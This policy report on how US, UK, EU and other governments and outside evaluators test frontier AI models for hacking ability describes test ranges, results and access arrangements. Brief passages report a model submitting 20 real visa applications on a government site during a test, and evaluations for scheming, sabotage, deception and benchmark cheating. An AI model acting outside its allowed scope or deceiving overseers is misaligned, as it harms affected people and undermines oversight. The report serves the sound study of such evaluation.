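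The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini. Most of what the public knows comes from people who heard about the meetings and spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and it probably leaves out many companies with less advanced models.

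During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several offices would share the work of reviewing it. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to the finished product but leaves less time to fix a problem.

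The framework excludes open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. This gap is strange because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall afterwards. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in Las Vegas that month that he wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world (*Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, Nextgov/FCW, 2026). The exclusion may not matter much while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, since their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. It would matter if an American company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos.

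As of 10 September, the White House had not published its framework for testing AI models (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised the framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

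It is hard to tell how many developers have taken part. Before the framework existed, OpenAI worked closely with the government ahead of the July launch of GPT-5.6, and Google said it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. These cases show that large developers will cooperate, at least soon after the government has taken a rival's models off the market. In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would make use of it. He didn't name any participating company or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean several things, including an ordinary subscription.

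In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. The administration hasn't explained how it will monitor whether they comply, ABC News reports.

### CAISSI

CAISI has the clearest record as a tester. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for pre-release testing and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

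Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Microsoft agreed to work with government scientists on tests for unexpected behaviour and to develop shared datasets. By May, the centre had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. No other civilian US government body is known to have comparable experience.

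CAISI's published work is also unusually useful to other testers. In its study of cheating, CAISI found faults in its own benchmarks and explained how to fix them. An agency that keeps its tests secret can't easily help others in this way.

CAISI's weakness is that nobody has to act on its advice. Transformer found that the centre had little influence on the June decision to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although its staff seem to have tested Mythos days earlier and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The decision resulted from a contest between people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. The centre also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

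OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may find fewer vulnerabilities, which would be unsurprising given its size, or it may give its findings to the government and the developers may leave them out of their reports.

The centre has had little stability. Fall took over after Burns's removal. In a statement on the May agreements, which MeriTalk quoted, he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding advanced AI. He resigned a few months later. The head of NIST, CAISSI's much larger parent, has since also been its acting director. In May the Commerce Department took down the section of its website describing the newest testing agreements, without explanation. In June the administration told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments.

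A bill in Congress would give CAISI a basis in law and commission a study of whether it should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, because the department's purpose of promoting economic growth may conflict with finding fault in a successful industry's products.

### The NSA

The NSA's advantage is its knowledge of real operations. It also has secure facilities where testers can work with classified material. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called the agency's expertise "world-class" in a letter to the White House released in June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). But he asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA. He argued that the centre had earned the trust of leading developers and had warned the public about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

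The NSA's independence is more doubtful. It belongs to the Department of War, which is in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA has its own arrangement with Anthropic and continues to use Mythos, but the company still has reason to worry about giving an unreleased model to part of a department it is suing.

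The NSA also can't easily show outsiders that its tests are sound. Its methods could be excellent, or they could have the same faults that CAISI found in its own benchmarks. Without published tasks or uncertainty figures, a company that disagrees with a designation can't find any error behind it.

### CISA and the National Cyber Director

CISA protects computer systems and doesn't break into foreign ones, so it has less reason than the NSA to value a model's attacking skill. The order gives it a part in designing the benchmarks. It also directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA would have a clear use for test results in that work. It could also tell testers which defences these organisations have, as most practice networks in current tests are built without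 that information.

CISA is still not an obvious choice to run the tests. It has no known record comparable to CAISI's in testing advanced models, and a second team would have to compete with CAISI for the same few specialists.

The National Cyber Director is better placed to settle disputes between agencies than to test models. Cairncross's office can bring the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department together, and the order requires the NSA to consult it. But he answers to the president and promotes American open-source AI abroad. If his office also ran the tests, it would be judging products it was encouraging other countries to adopt.

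### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using testers from outside the agencies, at federally funded research and development centres. These centres work mainly for the government but are usually run by universities or nonprofits. The federation suggests four with experience of classified work: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

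Under its plan, the agencies named in the order would still write the benchmarks. The Pentagon would assign each model to a centre, and the developer would give that centre access. The centre would run the tests in a secure environment, keep full logs, and send the government a classified report on its methods, results and limitations. The NSA's director would then make the final decision. The government already divides the work in a similar way for cloud computing, where accredited assessors examine a company's security and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk.

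The centres could report that a model exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is undetermined. An honest tester would need the third option when the confidence interval includes the threshold. For example, if a model solved 60 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 50% to 70%, so the test wouldn't show whether the model exceeded a threshold of 65%.

The federation's main argument for these centres' independence is that they take no money from the developers. But all four take money from the government agencies that sponsor them, and those agencies have duties under the order. A centre that depends on the Pentagon may hesitate to contradict the Pentagon's own spy agency. The plan would add a second expert review of each decision, at an estimated cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year. The reports would remain classified, so the public would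 still have to trust the result.

Lawmakers have also considered moving CAISSI to the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, has long experience of national security work and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The move would take the centre out of a department whose purpose is economic growth. It might also disrupt a small team that has lost two directors in a year.

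| Body | Expertise | Access to models | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Testing AI models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | No product to sell, but exposed to political pressure | Published its methods and results until June 2026 |
| NSA | Real attacks and military defence | Wants all models; hasn't named participants | Uses the models itself | Classified benchmarks and threshold |
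| CISA | Defending civilian systems | Through the framework | Defensive mission; part of the administration | Has had unclear rules for choosing partners |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinating policy | Through the framework | White House office that promotes US open-source AI | Framework unpublished |
| Federally funded research centres (proposed) | Classified cyber and machine-learning work | Through the Pentagon | No income from developers; agencies sponsor them | Classified reports |

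### CAISSI and the White House

In October CAISSI's position changed again. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. The officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

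The Associated Press reported on 8 November, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. The White House didn't answer specific questions about it. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change but differ on the details. A formal transfer would at least make clear who was in charge. Under an informal arrangement, NIST remains officially responsible while someone else may be giving instructions.

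Critics fear that political appointees could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to lead this work. The fear is reasonable, because in the past year the White House has already removed one director for reasons that seem to have had little to do with competence. But the reports of closer White House control do not show that anybody has changed a test result.

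Others think the centre will gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. Its tests don't protect anyone if nobody with power reads the results. The June export controls support this view, because CAISI belonged to the Commerce Department and seems to have tested the model, but had little effect on the outcome.

Both sides could be right. A tester gains influence by presenting results to the people who decide, and it loses independence if those people can also choose the method, change the conclusions or dismiss the staff. CAISI's scientists could brief the White House every week without giving it control over their work. For instance, they could set the method and the pass mark before each test, and file a signed report with NIST before any briefing, so that there would be a record of the original conclusion if an official later wanted a different one.

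### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton as directing broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, well beyond intelligence. The force is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

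The force has so far dealt with incidents more than with tests. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a real government website during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The State Department processed none of the applications.

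The force responded by telling all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but didn't specify any penalty for failing to comply (Aydogan, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary joint guidance on handling incidents.

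Incident reports could improve testing because they describe what models do outside tests. An evaluator who learned about the visa applications could build a test in which the practice form fails and the model can reach the real one. Michael's office would have to share the reports with the people who design the tests, and the force hasn't said publicly whether that will happen.

Its creation also gives intelligence and defence agencies more influence. An intelligence chief now coordinates AI policy, a Pentagon official is designing the system for reporting incidents, and the NSA's director decides which models need special treatment. CAISI still has the most experience of testing models in public, but it has no permanent director to speak for it.

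### Dividing the work

No single agency has everything a good tester needs, so it is probably best to divide the work. CAISI should run most of the tests because it has the agreements and the experience, and most questions about a model's hacking ability can be answered without secret information. ExploitBench, for example, uses flaws that Google has already fixed and made public.

The NSA should advise on which skills matter to real attackers, and test only what has to remain classified. For example, it may need to check whether a model can defeat a particular military defence. CISA could supply realistic descriptions of hospitals' and utilities' networks. Somebody outside the NSA should review its designations, and one of the federally funded centres could do this even if CAISI ran the tests.

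This may be too many agencies for a 30-day review. The White House has already complained about coordination with the Commerce Department, and a developer may not want to answer the same questions three times. One lead tester with a single point of contact would reduce the burden. NIST, the NSA and CISA have issued joint guidance, which suggests they can work together, although writing guidance is easier than agreeing that a particular company's model is dangerous.

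The case for putting the NSA in charge would be stronger if its secret tests caught dangerous models that CAISI's tests missed. To find out, the government could have both agencies test the same ten models without seeing each other's results, then have a cleared reviewer compare the rankings. If the rankings matched, the classified process would add little to the public one. If they didn't, the reviewer could look at the models on which the agencies disagreed and work out whether the NSA had found a real threat or made a mistake.

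## How do Britain, the European Union and other governments test models?

In Britain, a civilian institute tests models and the national cyber agency advises it. The United States has yet to settle on such a division of work. Unlike Britain, the European Union has the legal power to demand access to a model, but it is still building the capacity to use that power. Several other governments have set up institutes, nearly all without legal powers.

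### How Britain's institute works

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not part of an intelligence agency. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

The institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Its work covers capability, safeguards and human uplift. Some of its access is based on written agreements, such as a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

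For example, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, with the cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, but customers did not learn the results until the institute published them on 1 December.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and so has some of the same knowledge of real attacks as the NSA. It reviews the design of UK AISI's hardest tests and helped the institute tighten its security after the July incident. It also turns the findings into advice that non-specialists can act on. When UK AISI published its December results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

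UK AISI publishes more about its methods than most government testers. Its reports usually give the number of attempts, the computing budget and how the test was easier than a real attack.

### What its tests found in the first half of 2026

One of the institute's measures is the time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in the time a human expert would need, for a model to complete it with a given reliability. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

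In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. At the earlier rate the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the later rate almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

Nobody can say by how much, because the test was nearly too easy for the two models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though UK AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with older models. The institute had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The trend before Mythos Preview is more robust than these weaknesses suggest, because leaving out any single model still gives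 a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

UK AISI also gathered evidence from the cyber ranges. When it first tested Mythos Preview, in April, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about how it would handle industrial controls.

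Anthropic later gave the institute a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The rise from three to six is weak evidence by itself, because a gap at least that large, in either direction, could appear in about a quarter of such comparisons even if both versions had the same underlying success rate. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

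GPT-5.5's results show how much small samples can vary. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones, and UK AISI's later account gives three in ten. The finding that mattered to officials was that a second company had a model with this ability within weeks of the first, and either figure supports it.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI had admitted that undefended networks would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. The network follows many recommended security practices, and its builders left no deliberate way in. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to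 test whether a model can find and exploit an attack path that nobody planted.

This removes one of the main objections to the earlier ranges, which was that they had a route built in. Zero Energy, like a real company, might not have had one.

Two OpenAI models solved the test the first time the institute used it. The figures below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

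| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost of model usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For the first time in its ranges, the institute also saw models form hypotheses, run experiments to check them, and build or repair their own tools when existing ones didn't work.

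GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, succeeded in all twelve of the runs it finished on this network, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Astra's figure also leaves out runs that did not finish, so its overall rate may have been lower than the table suggests. Neither qualification does much to reduce the difference between the two models.

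It is less certain how far the result applies to real companies. The range had no human security team, and somebody watching the network might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, but their chance of success against a company with alert defenders could be lower than in the test.

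UK AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The test couldn't establish this alone, because OpenAI's definition refers to many well-protected systems and Zero Energy is only one. The support is still valuable because a company's statement that its own model is dangerous could be marketing, whereas UK AISI doesn't sell models and reached a similar conclusion.

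Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that officials had not expected a model to solve the range until 2027. The institute's own trend helps to explain the surprise. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, models can handle tasks about twice as long by the end of a five-month project to build a range as they could at the start.

The results also help show how long defenders have before anyone can download models with similar abilities. UK AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as private models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the same gap held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had built by September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear in the first half of 2027. But UK AISI warns that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models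 will match the more recent jumps, and when it assessed Kimi K3 with CAISI in July, they found that model still well behind the leading American models.

### What Britain can't do without a law

UK AISI can't make a developer hand over a model or fix a fault that the institute finds. The published Zero Energy results cover models from one company. UK AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test models from other laboratories in future, but those laboratories can decline. If one did, the public would know less about its models than about those of companies that cooperated.

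The second limit matters when a test result is bad. If OpenAI had decided to sell GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards after seeing it break into Zero Energy twelve times, the institute could have published its findings and told ministers, but it could not have delayed the launch.

A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

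The compact, an agreement among governments, could make independent checks normal and would put pressure on companies whose home governments had signed. It would not by itself give UK AISI the right to test any model, but a British law could, for any model on sale in Britain.

Such a law could delay launches in Britain, because the leading developers are American and one that disliked the terms could release its models elsewhere first. A company may also speak more freely to researchers than to officials who can penalise it, but this objection is weaker because voluntary access depends on the goodwill of a few executives. A narrow law could leave the institute's research agreements unchanged and require only that developers of the most capable models provide access for a minimum period before release.

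### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add other models.

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Schwab and colleagues point out that even this regime, the strictest they studied, lets developers do the testing themselves instead of requiring an outside evaluator.

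A voluntary code of practice describes good testing in more detail, including human uplift studies. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't give it the legal presumption of compliance that an official European standard would. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models.

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers that UK AISI doesn't have. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through a programming interface or, where necessary, for the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

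A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The duties on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

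These are mainly powers to supervise models that are already on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, so officials may hear of it before launch. But the Act doesn't require them to test it by then. Testing after launch could be too late for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

The Commission also needs people to run the tests. It has bought expert help in five areas of systemic risk. METR, for instance, advises the AI Office on how to assess whether people could lose control of a model. In a 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission committed to funding an EU evaluation capacity, including for cybersecurity, by 2027. Until that exists, the AI Office could demand access to a model like GPT-6.2 Astra but would have to borrow or commission a range as demanding as Zero Energy.

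Some observers doubt that the Commission will use its powers against the largest American companies. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, who argues that enforcement against these companies is politically fragile and that the Act's implementation has been delayed repeatedly. Companies have little reason to cooperate if they expect the Commission never to use its powers. Completing one evaluation of a leading model and publishing the result would address this doubt better than further guidance.

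### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues counted individual provisions in laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills as of 30 July 2026. They covered the EU and nineteen countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, India, Brazil and Kenya, but left out the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models.

They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in sixteen jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, including some that offer a choice between the two. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those require the company that built the model to evaluate it: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework law.

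These counts measure what governments have written down, not how much testing they do. Britain's most important work, for example, appears in no statute. New South Wales accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 provisions, mostly because it has detailed rules for its own agencies. Most of the provisions name a kind of test without specifying the benchmark, the threshold or what counts as failure, so a developer could comply by running an easy test.

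| Government | How it approaches testing | Binding duty on the developer to evaluate its model |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK AISI tests models that companies submit | None |
| EU | Developers test; the AI Office can evaluate | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| South Korea | Legal duties on AI businesses | Yes |
| Canada | Government institute, with a voluntary code | None |
| Japan | Tests required of suppliers to government | None outside procurement |
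| Singapore | Published tests and toolkits | None |

Canada's approach resembles Britain's on a smaller scale. In its 2026 strategy, Canada promises to expand its institute, and the national research council has advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. An expert the researchers interviewed said that the country's voluntary code has little influence because the major developers haven't signed it.

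Japan uses its buying power by requiring companies that sell generative AI to the government to pass checks before release and again after a major update. An expert there said that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, so the government may have more influence than its lack of binding law suggests. Singapore's main contribution is a practical toolkit, AI Verify, which lists specific technical attacks for testers to try. It is open to any company and voluntary. India also publishes methods but does not require developers to use them.

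Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would impose evaluation duties on developers, but none has passed. Peru, South Africa, Switzerland and Taiwan have no rules on evaluating these models.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. A small country may not need that power if it can rely on a larger neighbour's tests, since the same model usually goes on sale everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether EU rules change the models sold elsewhere. One side argues that a developer can satisfy the EU with extra paperwork and leave the model unchanged. The other replies that the EU's code calls for safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary between markets. Cyber safeguards probably fit the second view when they are trained into the model, and the first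 when they are filters that a company can switch on by country.

### Do different institutes get the same answer?

Relying on another government's test makes sense only if the same test would give the same result elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) exists partly to make results consistent across countries. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and its members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and Singapore. In 2025 members ran a joint exercise on AI agents that included cyber tasks. They focused on how to run such tests rather than on the models' scores, so the exercise is better evidence of why results differ than of how much they differ.

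The two institutes that assessed Kimi K3 agreed on a common account within a week. Because they published a single set of results, it is unclear whether they would have reached the same figures separately.

For a direct check, two institutes would run the same model on the same range without seeing each other's scores. Ten runs each would be too few, because each institute would need about 42 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, each institute would spend roughly $7,000 on model usage, which is very little compared with the cost of spending five months building a range. Getting permission would be harder, because the developer would have to give both governments a version without safeguards, and the institute that owned the range would have to trust the other to keep the range's design secret.

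### Voluntary access or a legal right?

Nearly all the useful public evidence so far has come from tests that companies allowed voluntarily. UK AISI has tested unreleased models with their safeguards off, and companies have cooperated even when the results were alarming. Legal rights to test models have not yet produced comparable evidence.

The terms of voluntary access can make test results hard to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers third-party assessments in general, finds that developers usually grant deep access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Readers of a favourable result therefore can't tell whether the developer agreed to an easy test or stopped a harder one.

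A right to test would settle when tests happen and make refusals visible, but it would not give testers everything they need. A company can obey an access order and still supply a slow connection, leave the filters on, or take days to answer a technical question. Officials who don't know what to ask for may not notice. The EU would therefore get more from its powers if it first learned how cooperative tests work, as Britain has.

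Britain, by contrast, already knows how much time and which version of a model it needs, so it could pass a law requiring developers to give notice before launch, allow a minimum testing period, provide a version without safeguards and let the government publish a summary. The minimum period matters because four days, though enough to run Zero Energy a dozen times, would not have been enough to find out how much GPT-6.2 Astra helps a novice.

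## What can evaluators outside government do?

A few outside evaluators now work inside AI companies for long enough to see how staff train, monitor and use a model. METR, a nonprofit, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). By comparison, UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. But very little of the outside evaluators' work measures hacking ability, so it can't yet replace government cyber tests.

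### The main evaluators

Irregular, which built CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber, does the most public work on cyber. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of its o3 model to the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). OpenAI also arranged outside tests of GPT-5's offensive cyber skills.

METR estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, studies whether they act against their developers' wishes, and helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research looks for deception. According to its *Scheming research*, it checked GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

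Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies manipulation, child safety and agents that go out of control. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting company Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

### What each grade of access allows

What an evaluator can conclude depends on how much the company lets it see.

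| Access | Example | What the evaluator can judge | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | An ordinary customer account | What the product does for customers | What the model could do without its filters |
| Model before release | Early versions of o3 | How capable that version is | Whether the company will sell the same version |
| Internal documents | METR's review of an Anthropic risk report | Whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence | What the company left out |
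| Internal models and their reasoning | METR's study of four companies | How the strongest models behave | How staff use and monitor them |
| Employee-like access | METR at Anthropic | Whether the company does what it says | Whether the company is hiding something |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could break into a hospital's network. With a customer account, the evaluator would probably run into the filters, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's safeguards on. The evaluator would learn something about the filters but almost nothing about the model's skill. With access to a version without safeguards, the evaluator could test that skill properly.

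METR has used internal documents to check a company's reasoning. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reader with this access can spot a weak argument but may not know what to ask to uncover a missing fact.

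For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models. They also let METR read the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

Evaluators with employee-like access can investigate things that nobody thought to show them. Before the Hugging Face attack, for instance, OpenAI had monitoring software but wasn't running it on the tests involved. An outsider with only a copy of the model couldn't have discovered this, but someone with access to the company's systems might have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it wants to do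 such work, but the facts of the case support it.

To measure only a model's hacking skill, evaluators need the right version of the model with its safeguards off, and enough time and computing power. They don't need employee-like access, but deeper access helps them confirm that the company supplied those things.

Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and run up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that kept an unreleased model on its own computers would have much more to lose, which is a good reason to do the work on the developer's premises.

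### METR's terms at Anthropic

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's staff had begun. They number six, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and have company equipment and desks. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

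METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

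METR's 11-week study shows how much redaction can matter, although its broader terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR looked at performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica notes the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, so readers have good reason to want the underlying evidence.

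Redaction had been a much smaller problem in March, when METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage. It had five redactions, and METR thought publishing the missing passages would do little to improve public understanding of the risk. The difference probably lies in the subject, since a company's methods for speeding up research are among its most valuable secrets. A cyber assessment might be easier to publish. It would have to omit working exploits, but its success rates and computing budgets would help competitors much less than research methods would.

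Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full study on 27 November. White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

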